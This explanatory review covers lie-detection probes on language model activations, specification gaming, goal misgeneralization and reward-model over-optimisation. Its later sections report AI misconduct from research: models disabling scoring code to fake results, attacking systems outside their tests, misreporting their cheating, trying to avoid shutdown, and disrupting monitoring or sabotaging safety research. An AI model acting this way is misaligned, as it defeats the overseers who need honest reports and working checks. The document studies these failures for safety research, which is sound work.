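A language model can state a falsehood by mistake or while representing the truth internally, and the text may look the same either way. To detect lies, researchers therefore train probes on the model's activations. Most probes are linear. They compute a score, *w*·*h* + *b*, where *h* is the list of activations at one layer and training sets the weights *w* and the constant *b*. The probe classifies a reply as deceptive if its score is high.

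The hard part is finding honest and dishonest examples that differ only in honesty. Lying was among the weakest features in the contests between features described earlier, so a lie detector could learn almost any other difference between the examples instead.

Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, describe a popular method that Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and co-workers developed:

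1. The researchers tell the model to pretend to be an honest person, or to pretend to be a deceptive one.
2. In both cases they insert the same statement as the model's reply, such as a fact about the blue whale.
3. They record the activations for the reply, leaving out the last five tokens so that the statement is often incomplete.
4. They train the probe to tell which instruction the model received.

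Since the reply is identical in both cases, the probe learns what the instruction changes inside the model. Those changes could include an intention to deceive, but also the topic of deception or playing an unpleasant character. The method still produced good early results, with AUCs above 0.96 on tests that included concealed insider trading and sandbagging (deliberately underperforming on a test).

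### False alarms on honest text

In *Position*, a paper calling for stronger evidence in research on human-like misbehaviour in AI, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) tested two of Goldowsky-Dill's probes on Llama 3.3 70B. One probe was trained on instruction pairs and the other on role-play scenarios in which a character has a reason to lie. The new test texts looked deceptive but weren't meant to mislead anyone, such as one in which an actor rehearses a student's false excuse about a grandmother's surgery.

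Both probes wrongly flagged 87% to 100% of the texts in four of the tests, which included sarcasm, a game of "wrong answers only" and the actor's recital. Their false-alarm rates were below 36% when the model spoke as an alien visitor or when it paraphrased or translated somebody else's lie. When the model answered as a medieval peasant, the role-play probe wrongly flagged 96% of the texts and the instruction-pair probe flagged 4%.

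These probes mostly failed to flag the translated and paraphrased lies, so a lie in the text was not enough to trigger them reliably. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the probes respond to role-play, false information or the general subject of deception. The test was somewhat unfair to the instruction-pair probe, which had been trained on incomplete statements but was tested on activations from whole replies.

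### Testing probes on role-play

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, compared eight earlier probes. They asked three language models questions such as whether the Earth goes round the Sun, first as a helpful assistant and then as one of 15 characters with false beliefs, including a flat-earther and a Ptolemaic astronomer. This produced 8,916 replies. The researchers kept only questions that the models answered correctly as assistants, and they counted a character's false answer as a lie.

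Most of the probes seemed to work, with AUCs between 0.86 and 0.94 on Llama 3.3 70B. But every true answer had followed the assistant's prompt and every false answer had followed a character's prompt, so a probe could succeed by recognising the prompt. The researchers then placed both answers after the same character's prompt and retested the probes.

They also built three tests in which truth conflicts with something that usually accompanies it:

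- *Likelihood:* earlier examples in the prompt reward wrong answers, so the model is more likely to give a false answer than a true one.
- *Character's belief:* the model plays someone who privately believes something false, such as that 7 × 6 = 13, but has no instruction to say so.
- *Compliance:* the prompt asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets. The true answer, "(13)", breaks this instruction and the false answer, "[11]", follows it.

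The table gives AUCs for five of the earlier probes and a new one. An AUC near 0 means the probe almost always ranked false answers as more honest than true ones.

| What the probe learned from | Separate prompts | Same character's prompt | Likelihood | Character's belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Honest and dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
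| Role-play with a reason to lie | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| New probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The instruction-pair probe fell below chance once the prompts were the same. Two probes barely changed, and both had been trained on examples whose prompts gave no clue to the answer, which supports the idea that the other probes had partly relied on the prompts. But the two stable probes also failed the compliance test badly. If they only track compliance, their success with the characters is hard to explain, because a true answer disobeys the character's prompt too. They may have been responding to the brackets, or to a narrower kind of obedience.

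The new probe learned from simple facts about cities, Spanish words and chemical symbols. A third of its training examples came with an instruction to answer incorrectly, followed by either the right or the wrong answer. The label depended only on whether the answer was true, so neither the answer's likelihood nor whether it followed the instruction could predict the label across the training set. In the role-play tests, the probe's AUC was at least 0.900 for all three language models.

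Von Klinski and colleagues acknowledge that its perfect scores on the last three tests are less impressive because they had designed its training data to remove those cues. The role-play result is stronger evidence, since the training data contained no such characters. Other cues probably remain. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on all three conflict tests but scored only 0.171 when both answers followed the same character's prompt.

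The two groups also disagree about what a lie detector should detect. Gupta and colleagues label a medieval peasant's false statement honest because the speaker doesn't intend to deceive. Von Klinski and colleagues label a medieval physician's false statement a lie because it contradicts what the model says as an assistant, and because a user would receive the same misinformation either way. A probe that tracked factual truth perfectly would do very well on von Klinski and colleagues' test but would wrongly flag statements like the peasant's as lies.

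### One detector or many?

Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B to find out which design choices affect performance. The choice of instruction pair explained 70.6% of the variance in performance, compared with 2.7% for the layer, 2.5% for the set of facts and 0.6% for the choice of tokens. On Llama 3.3 70B, the instruction pair explained 71.0%. The researchers conclude that probes detect an intention to deceive rather than the content of a statement, but the same result would appear if each probe learned whatever happened to differ between its two instructions.

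They then wrote instructions for 16 kinds of deception, such as bluffing, concealment and white lies, and tested the probes on ten datasets. With the standard instruction pair, the average AUC was 0.689. The best single replacement, chosen on a small set of separate examples, raised the average to 0.721. Choosing the best specialised probe for each dataset raised it to 0.797.

The larger gain is an upper limit, because the researchers chose each probe after seeing its results on that dataset, and the best of 16 probes will look good partly by luck. To check whether luck explained the result, they chose the best probe on half of a dataset and tested all 16 on the other half. The chosen probe was also the best on the second half 45% of the time, compared with 6.25% by chance. On artificial datasets with a known kind of deception, the probe matched to that kind beat the standard one in 12 of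 16 cases.

The biggest improvement came on a dataset where models face pressure to contradict facts they know. The standard probe scored 0.374 there, worse than guessing, while a probe for lying under pressure scored 0.697. In one example, the standard probe flagged a truthful answer about the 737 MAX as deceptive when the model was playing a Boeing spokesperson, perhaps because a spokesperson would be expected to lie. A probe trained on instructions to tell outright lies correctly did not flag it. The standard probe also flagged a lot of harmless fiction.

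Another approach is to keep the training examples but restrict what the probe can use. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained a probe on role-play scenarios with Llama 3.1 8B. Its AUC was 0.706 on reports about insider trading and 0.606 on sandbagging. They then broke the model's activations down into *principal components*, the directions along which the activations vary most, and looked for a small set that would work on both the role-play scenarios and the new material.

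About 15 labelled examples from the new datasets were enough to choose components that raised the AUC to 0.929 on insider trading reports and 0.832 on sandbagging. The probe still learned its weights only from the role-play data. The activations therefore contained a usable signal that the original probe had missed.

A monitor would not normally have those labelled examples, so Yoo and Skapars also had a language model choose the components. It read the training texts that scored highest and lowest on each component and judged whether the difference between them would apply elsewhere. The 19 components it rated highest gave AUCs of 0.881 and 0.662, closing 78% of the gap on insider trading reports but only 25% on sandbagging. These results come from one language model and one training set. The components that the original probe weighted most heavily transferred no better than the full set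 of activations.

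## How does gaming a specification differ from learning a proxy?

Specification gaming starts with a flaw in the labels or the reward, so a system can do exactly what it was trained to do and still not do what its designers want. For example, someone training a lie detector has to decide what counts as a lie, and the labels may not match what the designers want to detect. In the stars and moons experiment and most of the hospital cases, the labels were right, but the model still learned a shortcut.

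### Labels that measure the wrong thing

Many US health systems offer extra nursing and appointments to patients with complex needs, whom they choose using commercial algorithms. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, had unusually full access to one of these algorithms. They could see its inputs, objective and predictions, as well as the later health of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. The algorithm used one year's insurance claims, but not race, to predict how much a patient's care would cost the next year. The hospital automatically selected patients above the 97th percentile for the extra care and referred those above the 55th to their doctors for a decision.

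At the 97th percentile, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients averaged 3.8. To estimate how much this mattered, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients on either side were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients among those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

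The algorithm predicted its label, cost, well. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, care went on to cost an average of $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients, so a given score meant roughly the same cost for both groups. But care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than care for White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons for this gap, including barriers to getting care and lower trust in doctors. Because of the gap, an accurate prediction of cost underestimated how ill Black patients were, and a more accurate one would have done the same.

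The researchers then trained three models in the same way on the same patients, changing only the label. The table describes the 3% of patients that each model scored highest.

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Cost of emergency visits and hospital stays | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
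| Number of active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the label nearly doubled the share of Black patients. The manufacturer repeated the original analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. It then worked with the researchers on a label that combined health and cost, which reduced the bias by 84%.

The algorithm underestimated Black patients' needs even in the population it was built for, so this failure did not require a distribution shift. Comparing the scores with patients' actual health revealed the error immediately, which a test set that used cost as its label could not have done.

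### Systems that exploit their objective

A cost predictor can't change the patients it scores. A system that takes actions can, and it may find situations in which its reward and its designers' purpose come apart. Examples of this were scattered across several lists until 2018, when the researcher Victoria Krakovna merged them into a master list, *Specification gaming examples in AI*, and invited readers to submit more. To qualify, a behaviour had to be clearly a hack and not just a poor solution. Krakovna and colleagues counted about 60 examples by 2020, including these four:

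| System | Stated objective | Purpose | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boat in a racing game | Hit green blocks along the course | Finish the race quickly | The boat circled, hitting the same blocks again and again |
| Robot arm with Lego | Raise the bottom face of the red block | Put the red block on the blue one | The arm turned the red block over |
| Robot gripper | Win the approval of a person watching through a camera | Grasp an object | The gripper hovered between the camera and the object |
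| Simulated walker | Move forward in the simulator | Learn to walk | The robot hooked its legs together and slid, thanks to a simulator bug |

A list like this shows how varied the problem is but not how common, since people submit the striking cases.

The boat earned points for hitting green blocks on its way round the course. An agent that gets a reward only at the finish line may almost never reach it by trial and error, so designers often add smaller rewards along the way, a practice called *reward shaping*. Some kinds of shaping are safe. Suppose that every position *s* on the course has a value Φ(*s*), which increases towards the finish, and that moving from *s* to *s*′ earns

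Φ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*).

These rewards add up to zero around any closed loop, because the boat loses on the way back whatever it gained on the way out. This is called *potential-based* shaping. The rewards from the green blocks didn't cancel out. If a loop passed three blocks worth 10 points each, every lap would earn another 30 points, and circling could earn more than finishing.

Better learning algorithms can make this kind of failure more likely. Krakovna and colleagues note that a strong algorithm might find an intricate way to exploit a small flaw in the reward, while a weaker one would miss it and end up closer to what the designers wanted. Unexpected solutions can also be welcome, as in 2016, when the Go program AlphaGo surprised experts with a move that proved pivotal in its second game against the champion Lee Sedol. Nobody called this gaming, because the designers wanted AlphaGo to win.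 Krakovna and colleagues place such solutions on the same spectrum as the flipped block and say there is no objective way to tell the two apart.

### When the feedback was right

An agent can also pursue the wrong goal when its reward is correct. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* with the video game CoinRun. The player starts on the left of each level and has to avoid enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

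Sometimes the agent ran into the coin on its way. A later paper, *CoinRun* (2023), reports that an agent trained like this got the coin in 59.13% of levels, while a program that just moved or jumped to the right at random got it in 55.50%. The trained agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at staying alive. Counting coins alone would make the agent look as if it had half learned the goal.

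Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels made the agent much more likely to go for the coin. They also built a maze game that rewarded the agent only for opening chests, each of which required a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to pick up every key. When tested with twice as many keys as chests, the agent routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were useless.

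To define goal misgeneralization precisely, the researchers compared two explanations of an agent's path τ through a new environment. One is that the agent is pursuing some reward *R*. The other is that it is a "device" *d*, following a fixed pattern of behaviour that serves no goal:

- p<sub>agent</sub>(τ) = Σ<sub>R</sub> p(τ | *R*) p(*R*)
- p<sub>device</sub>(τ) = Σ<sub>d</sub> p(τ | *d*) p(*d*)

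An agent has misgeneralized its goal if it earns little of the intended reward and p<sub>agent</sub> is on average larger than p<sub>device</sub>. This definition excludes an agent that merely breaks down. The researchers calculated these probabilities for a small grid world but relied on the agents' visible behavior in the video games.

Shah and colleagues add that the system must still be capable of the intended task, and they describe a failure that nobody had designed. DeepMind had trained an agent to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed each time. The agent was often accompanied by a partner that knew the order, so it learned to follow the partner. At test time, the researchers replaced the partner with one that visited the spheres in the wrong order. The agent followed it anyway and did far worse than an agent moving at random, even though it could observe the penalties.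 When the researchers instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck, which was a failure of ability.

Something similar happened without any reward. Shah and colleagues gave the language model Gopher ten worked examples of arithmetic with two unknown values, in which the model asked the user for each value before answering. When they asked Gopher to evaluate 6 + 2, it asked what 6 was. The examples were all correct, but they fitted two rules, "ask for what you don't know" and "always ask something first".

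These cases differ from the boat in how the training reward scored the unwanted behaviour. The boat earned more points by circling than by racing, whereas the CoinRun agent earned nothing for running past the coin, and the agent that followed the bad guide earned penalties.

### What would the reward have been?

Researchers often use *outer alignment* to mean the match between what the designers want and the stated objective, and *inner alignment* to mean the match between the stated objective and what the system pursues. In these terms, specification gaming is a failure of outer alignment, and goal misgeneralization is a failure of inner alignment.

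In *“Inner Alignment Failures” Which Are Actually Outer Alignment Failures* (2020), John Wentworth argues that failures to generalise are outer alignment failures. Training maximises average reward over the training environments. If a system can achieve the highest possible average and still behave badly in use, that average was a poor proxy for what the designers wanted. On this view, the CoinRun designers' mistake was putting every coin on the right. Krakovna and colleagues' use of "task specification" is consistent with this, since the term covers the choice of training environment as well as the reward.

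A commenter objected that no training environment can include everything a system will encounter in use, so almost any failure after training would count as an outer failure. Wentworth later added that he and his critics had mostly been using different definitions. His critics counted failures to generalise as inner failures, and he did not.

Even when the reward and the environment are treated separately, it can be unclear which failure has occurred. Shah and colleagues imagine an AI system that writes code. Human programmers review each contribution and click "merge" if it is good, and the system learns from their decisions. Much later, it starts bribing programmers to click. If the objective was the programmers' honest opinion of the code, the system is pursuing the wrong goal despite correct feedback, but if it was the click itself, bribery satisfies the objective and the system is gaming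 its specification. Nobody offered a bribe during training, so the training record fits both descriptions. Choosing between them depends on what reward the system would have received if it had bribed a programmer during training.

When a program scores the task, we can tell the two apart by running that program on new cases. On a CoinRun level where the coin has been moved, the reward code still gives 10 points for touching the coin and none for running past it, so an agent that runs past it is following a learned proxy.

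A reward that the program never gave during training cannot have affected what the agent learned. Suppose a programmer had mistakenly written the CoinRun reward to give 10 points for reaching the place where the coin usually stood, instead of for reaching the coin. In the training levels, both versions would have given points at the same moments and produced the same agent. Its behaviour on new levels would count as specification gaming under the mistaken reward and goal misgeneralization under the correct one. Correcting the mistake would have changed the agent only if some training levels had the coin elsewhere.

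Shah and colleagues avoid much of this by asking only whether the feedback during training was correct, though even that can be hard to establish. InstructGPT, an early language model that OpenAI trained on human preferences, gave detailed advice on shoplifting. It might have learned to be informative from harmless questions alone and then done the same with harmful ones, which would be goal misgeneralization. But OpenAI had told the people rating its answers to put helpfulness above harmlessness, so they may have rewarded answers like this one. One of InstructGPT's developers guessed that the raters were inconsistent, and Shah and colleagues left the case open.

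### Cheating by language model agents

The boat had no information about what a race was for, but language models can often identify what their users want, and some still game their scoring. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, gave OpenAI's model o3 programming and AI research tasks with automatic scoring. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes one task, which was to write a fast program. o3 instead found the correct answer that the scoring system had already calculated, returned it, and disabled the code for measuring the program's speed. o3 answered "no" all ten times it was asked whether this plan followed the user's intentions.

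METR found that o3 cheated in 0.7% of its runs on one set of tasks, HCAST. Cheating was more than 43 times as common on another set, RE-Bench, where o3 eventually cheated in every run of one task. METR suggests the rate was higher because o3 could see the whole scoring function in RE-Bench, though those tasks may also have been harder.

Telling o3 not to cheat made little difference. On one task, it planned to cheat in 80% of runs with the original instructions, 80% when told not to cheat, and 95% when told to use only methods the designer probably intended. Each figure comes from 20 runs, and the standard error at 80% is about nine percentage points, so the last instruction probably didn't increase cheating.

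METR points out that models receive no reward for their scores on its tests. The cheating is more likely a habit from training, where similar tasks did offer a reward. If so, both failures contributed, because flawed scoring rewarded cheating in training and the model kept pursuing a high score after the reward was gone. A study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, gives this some support. According to *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), the researchers fine-tuned o3 to hold particular beliefs about what its users and its grader preferred, then made those preferences conflict. The model strongly favoured the grader, and did so more as its training progressed.

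The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested later models by having them break into simulated computer systems to find a hidden string of characters. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (2026) reports that every model tried to cheat at least some of the time, for example by searching the internet for solutions or attacking systems outside the test. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* (2026) gives a rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4. One task was impossible to solve because AISI had set it up incorrectly. The model working on it ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation system, which set off a security alert.

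The models also gave unreliable accounts of what they had done. When asked afterwards, they called their cheating wrong less than half the time. Some described it as allowed, perhaps because they had misunderstood the rules.

Rogero, writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, collected other cases from 2026. The most serious came in July, when OpenAI models attacked the AI repository Hugging Face and several other organisations, apparently to find answers to a test. Rogero uses "reward hacking" broadly enough to include the pneumonia detector that recognised hospitals. The labels did not lead that network to the hospital cue, so it would belong with CoinRun under Shah and colleagues' distinction.

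The newest figures come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. It includes a reward hacking test of 20 models. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. According to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), the rate was 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

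Each score is an average over 25 scenarios, so a single scenario can change it by at most 4 percentage points. One scenario could therefore explain the difference between GPT-6.2 Astra and the two Claude models, but not the difference between 0.8% and 62.8%.

### Why the rates are not comparable

It would be a mistake to conclude from these figures that models cheated more in December 2026 than in June 2025, or less. The tests counted different things:

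| Model and test | What counted as cheating | What the rate is a share of | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3, HCAST tasks (June 2025) | Exploiting the scoring code or the task's setup | All runs | 0.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 Max, coding benchmark (June 2026) | Retrieving a known solution | Successful solutions only | 63% |
| GPT-5.4, hacking tasks (July 2026) | Breaking the rules or leaving the task's scope, even unsuccessfully | All runs | 14.1% |
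| Gemini 3.8 Flash, 25 scenarios (December 2026) | Fooling the scorer, defeating the task's purpose or crossing a boundary | All runs, averaged by scenario | 62.8% |

The figure for Claude Opus 4.8 Max comes from the software company Cursor, as reported in Rogero's review. Gray Swan's definition of cheating is also broad. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that was supposed to free up space in shared file storage. It deleted a large file that another team was still using, which could also have been carelessness.

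Some behaviour is hard to classify even under a single definition. On one METR task, models often tried to read an answer file that didn't exist. METR counted these attempts as reward hacking, even though they couldn't succeed, because they looked like a habit learned from cheating in training.

Detection methods also miss cases. METR compared two methods on runs by an older Claude model. A search for suspiciously high scores found three cheating runs and a language model monitor found four, but only two runs were in both sets. Because detection can miss cases, AISI describes its own rates as lower bounds. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) tested three methods on programming tasks. A language model judge worked very well in clear cases, while checking programs against extra hidden tests added little.

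How often models cheat depends as much on the tasks as on the method, particularly on how easy it is to cheat and how hard it is to succeed honestly. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, gave 13 models tasks with natural opportunities to cheat, such as skipping a check or guessing an answer from nearby files. At least one model never cheated, but Rogero notes that models with clean records on Thaman's standard tasks could start cheating on harder versions. *Quickly assessing reward hacking-like behavior in LLMs* found that small changes to the prompt also had a large effect, and concluded that such tests are noisy and easy to game.

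Comparisons within one test are more reliable, because every model faces the same tasks and the same judge. Even so, they have produced mixed results on whether more capable models cheat more. AISI saw no clear trend. Of the other studies in Rogero's review, two found that cheating generally increased with capability, though each found an exception in one developer's models, and another found that cheating decreased.

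### Does cheating spread to other misconduct?

A model that learns to exploit a scoring program might learn only that, or it might become more willing to break rules in general. In 2025, Mia Taylor and colleagues fine-tuned language models on more than a thousand examples of harmless cheating, such as exploiting the way a grader scored a poem. The models then cheated in new settings. One of them, GPT-4.1, also gave some users dangerous advice and tried to avoid being shut down, although its training examples involved neither.

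*Supervised finetuning on low-harm reward hacking generalises* tested whether minor cheating leads to serious cheating. The researchers generated 8,993 tasks and trained a model on examples of cheating that did little harm. The model then cheated more on tasks where cheating would do serious harm. However, the tasks were artificial and similar to one another, so the model may only have recognised a familiar kind of task.

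Both experiments trained models directly on examples of cheating, whereas Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) let a model learn through reinforcement learning that cheating was rewarded. They first trained it on invented documents that described ways to cheat, then on programming tasks that Anthropic had used to train real models. Once the model was cheating successfully in more than 2% of attempts, it behaved worse on all six of their tests of misconduct. A comparison model trained on the same tasks while the researchers discouraged cheating did not get worse in this way, so the programming training itself is unlikely to have been the cause.

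According to Rogero, the misconduct included deception, disrupting monitoring and sabotaging safety research. Further training on human feedback removed it from casual conversations but not from more complex tasks. The misconduct spread much less when the training instructions said that cheating was acceptable, a technique called *inoculation prompting*. So the effect seems to depend on whether the model learns to cheat against its instructions, not only on the cheating itself. InternetUA mentions another Anthropic study, from August 2026, in which models that learned to cheat in training went on to more serious misconduct.

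How readily this happens varies between models. The invented documents gave Anthropic's model a head start, and other researchers have struggled to produce even ordinary cheating through reinforcement learning. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes an attempt with about 750 programming problems and 26 kinds of exploit. Progress was slow, and the researchers suspect this was because Qwen 3 models tend not to carry cheating over from one problem to another. When they trained models directly on examples of cheating, OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS models carried it over to other problems much more readily than Qwen 3 did.

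## What happens when a learned classifier supplies the reward?

A program can check whether code passes its tests, but not whether advice is sound or an explanation is clear. To train a model on tasks that a program can't check, developers collect human judgements, train a reward model to predict them, and use its scores as the reward. A reward model is a kind of classifier and can learn shortcuts like any other. A misleading cue can make it misjudge answers, just as one can make a spam filter misjudge incoming mail. In a reward model, the cue also changes what the model being trained writes, because training makes high-scoring answers more common.

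### From comparisons to scores

People who label the training data usually see two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, turns these choices into scores. It gives each answer a reward *r* and assumes that people choose answer A over answer B with probability

σ(*r*(A) − *r*(B)), where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−*z*</sup>).

Two answers with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of winning, and a lead of 1 gives a 73% chance. The reward model is usually a language model that developers have modified to output a single number. Training makes the average of this loss as small as possible:

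−ln σ(*r*(chosen) − *r*(rejected)).

This is logistic regression applied to the difference between two answers, so a feature that is more common in chosen answers can get a positive weight even if it was not the reason for the choice. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) points out that the labels show which answer people preferred but not why.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 comparisons from a popular training set. When only one of the two answers was formatted as a list, people chose it 65.5% of the time. A reward model that learned nothing else would give every list a bonus of ln(0.655/0.345), or 0.64, even when the list made the answer no clearer. Between two answers with the same content, the model would score the list higher every time, rather than 65.5% of the time.

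The model that learns to write answers is called the *policy*. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), developers train it to maximise

E[*r*] − β KL(π, π<sub>ref</sub>),

where π is the policy, π<sub>ref</sub> is the model it started from, and the *KL divergence* measures how far the two have moved apart. The best possible policy multiplies the original probability of each answer by e<sup>*r*/β</sup> and rescales the results to add up to one. If β is 0.1, a bonus of 0.64 makes a list about 600 times as likely, relative to an equally good answer in prose, as it was before training.

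A simpler method, *best-of-n*, leaves the policy alone. It generates *n* answers to a prompt and returns the one with the highest score.

### Why stronger selection can backfire

Suppose that the quality and length of answers are unrelated, and that each has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The reward model's score is quality plus half of length. One answer in 100 has a quality of −1 and repeats itself until it is 14 standard deviations longer than average. Its score is −1 + 7 = 6, which is higher than practically any ordinary answer's. The table shows the averages for the answer that best-of-*n* returns.

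| *n* | Quality, without repetitive answers | Length, without repetitive answers | Quality, with 1% repetitive answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.01 |
| 4 | 0.92 | 0.46 | 0.85 |
| 16 | 1.58 | 0.79 | 1.20 |
| 64 | 2.10 | 1.05 | 0.63 |
| 256 | 2.53 | 1.26 | −0.73 |

Without the repetitive answers, selection adds half a unit of length for every unit of quality. Quality keeps rising, though at *n* = 256 it is below the 2.83 that selecting with a perfect score would reach. With the repetitive answers, quality rises and then falls, even though the average score goes up throughout. The chance that a batch contains a repetitive answer increases from 4% at *n* = 4 to 92% at *n* = 256.

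Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, ran into a similar problem in 2022 when it tried to make a story generator avoid violence. Astral Codex Ten's *Can This AI Save Teenage Spy Alex Rider From A Terrible Fate?* describes the project. Redwood trained a small language model on fan fiction, including about 4,300 stories about the teenage spy Alex Rider. People labelled the model's continuations as violent or not, and Redwood trained a classifier on their labels. It planned to generate many continuations and use one that the classifier rated very unlikely to be violent.

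In one example, the story had reached the point where a nuclear bomb was falling. The only continuation to pass the 0.8% threshold left the story and began an author's note, of the kind fan fiction writers use to address their readers. The generator didn't need to learn anything from the classifier to produce this, because author's notes were common in its training data and selection picked one out. Astral Codex Ten instead describes the note as a workaround that the generator seemed to have discovered. The classifier correctly scored the note as nonviolent, but it could not measure whether the story continued.

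The classifier also rated some violent passages as safe. Redwood paid people to find such passages and trained the classifier on 6,000 of them. Finding a new one then took an average of 26 minutes, up from 13. The retrained classifier still gave only a 0.04% chance of being violent to a passage that began as a gentle romance, had a character die when his knees exploded, and ended in text that resembled pornographic spam.

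### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control. *Goodhart's law* is now usually quoted as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant divided it into four variants in 2018, which *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises:

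- *Regressional:* the proxy and the goal are imperfectly correlated, so selecting for the proxy also selects for the difference between them. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. In the table, this is the extra length of the ordinary answers.
- *Extremal:* selection reaches extreme cases where the usual relationship between the proxy and the goal no longer holds, as with the repetitive answers.
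- *Causal:* the proxy and the goal occur together, but raising the proxy does not raise the goal. Thorough answers tend to be long, but padding an answer does not make it thorough.
- *Adversarial:* somebody with different aims exploits the proxy, like the spammers who added good words to their advertisements.

The regressional, extremal and causal variants of Goodhart's law can all affect a reward model even when nobody is trying to cheat. The adversarial variant would arise if a policy recognised what its grader rewarded and wrote for the grader instead of the user.

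*Embedded Agency* describes regressional Goodhart as the easiest to deal with, because we can use Bayes' rule to calculate how far to discount a high score. For ordinary answers in the example, expected quality is 0.8 times the score. Extremal Goodhart is harder to anticipate because behaviour can change sharply with little warning.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that the damage depends on how often the proxy is wrong by a very large amount. They call Goodhart's law weak if heavy optimisation does nothing for the goal, and strong if it does harm. The law is strong in the example because the repetitive answers are worse than average. If they had been average, heavy selection would have gained almost nothing but done no harm.

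### Measuring over-optimisation

Plotting such a curve for real language models would require people to judge huge numbers of answers. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton replaced the people with a fixed "gold" reward model. They trained other reward models on its labels for pairs of answers, optimised against these proxies, and scored the results with the gold model.

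The gold score rose at first and then fell, which they called *overoptimization*. With *d* for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and *a* and *b* for constants that depend on the reward model, the curves were close to

- best-of-*n*: *R*(*d*) = *d*(*a* − *bd*)
- reinforcement learning: *R*(*d*) = *d*(*a* − *b* ln *d*)

The best-of-*n* curve peaks at *d* = *a*/(2*b*) and the reinforcement learning curve at *d* = e<sup>*a*/*b* − 1</sup>. The constants *a* and *b* changed smoothly with the size of the reward model. It was less clear how they depend on the amount of preference data, and *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that the study found no law for this relationship.

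The gold model was itself a learned model, so these curves show how far one model's scores drift from another's, and people might have judged the answers differently. The pattern also appears without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train the policy directly on the comparisons, and used GPT-4's judgements as the gold standard. The reinforcement learning formula fitted those results well. Correcting for length did not prevent over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

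### What reward models score too highly

Reward models are best known for favouring long answers, but newer ones can penalise length instead. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school maths problems. Each test compared a wrong answer of about 184 words with a correct one, which was either a similar length or padded to about 477 words. The oldest reward model, based on DeBERTa, did no better than chance when the lengths were similar but usually picked the correct answer when it was padded. Several newer models were less likely to pick the correct answer when it was padded. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for long answers, and seem to have overcorrected.

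Expressing doubt also lowers an answer's score. When correct answers began with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think", the models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. All five models scored wrong answers higher when stated directly than when hedged. A policy trained on such scores would learn to sound certain whether or not it was right.

Fein and colleagues then added the user's suggested answer to each question that the reward model had got right without a suggestion.

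| Reward model | Agrees when the user is wrong | Agrees when the user is right |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 63% | 60% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58% | 99.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43% | 84% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 31% | 89% |
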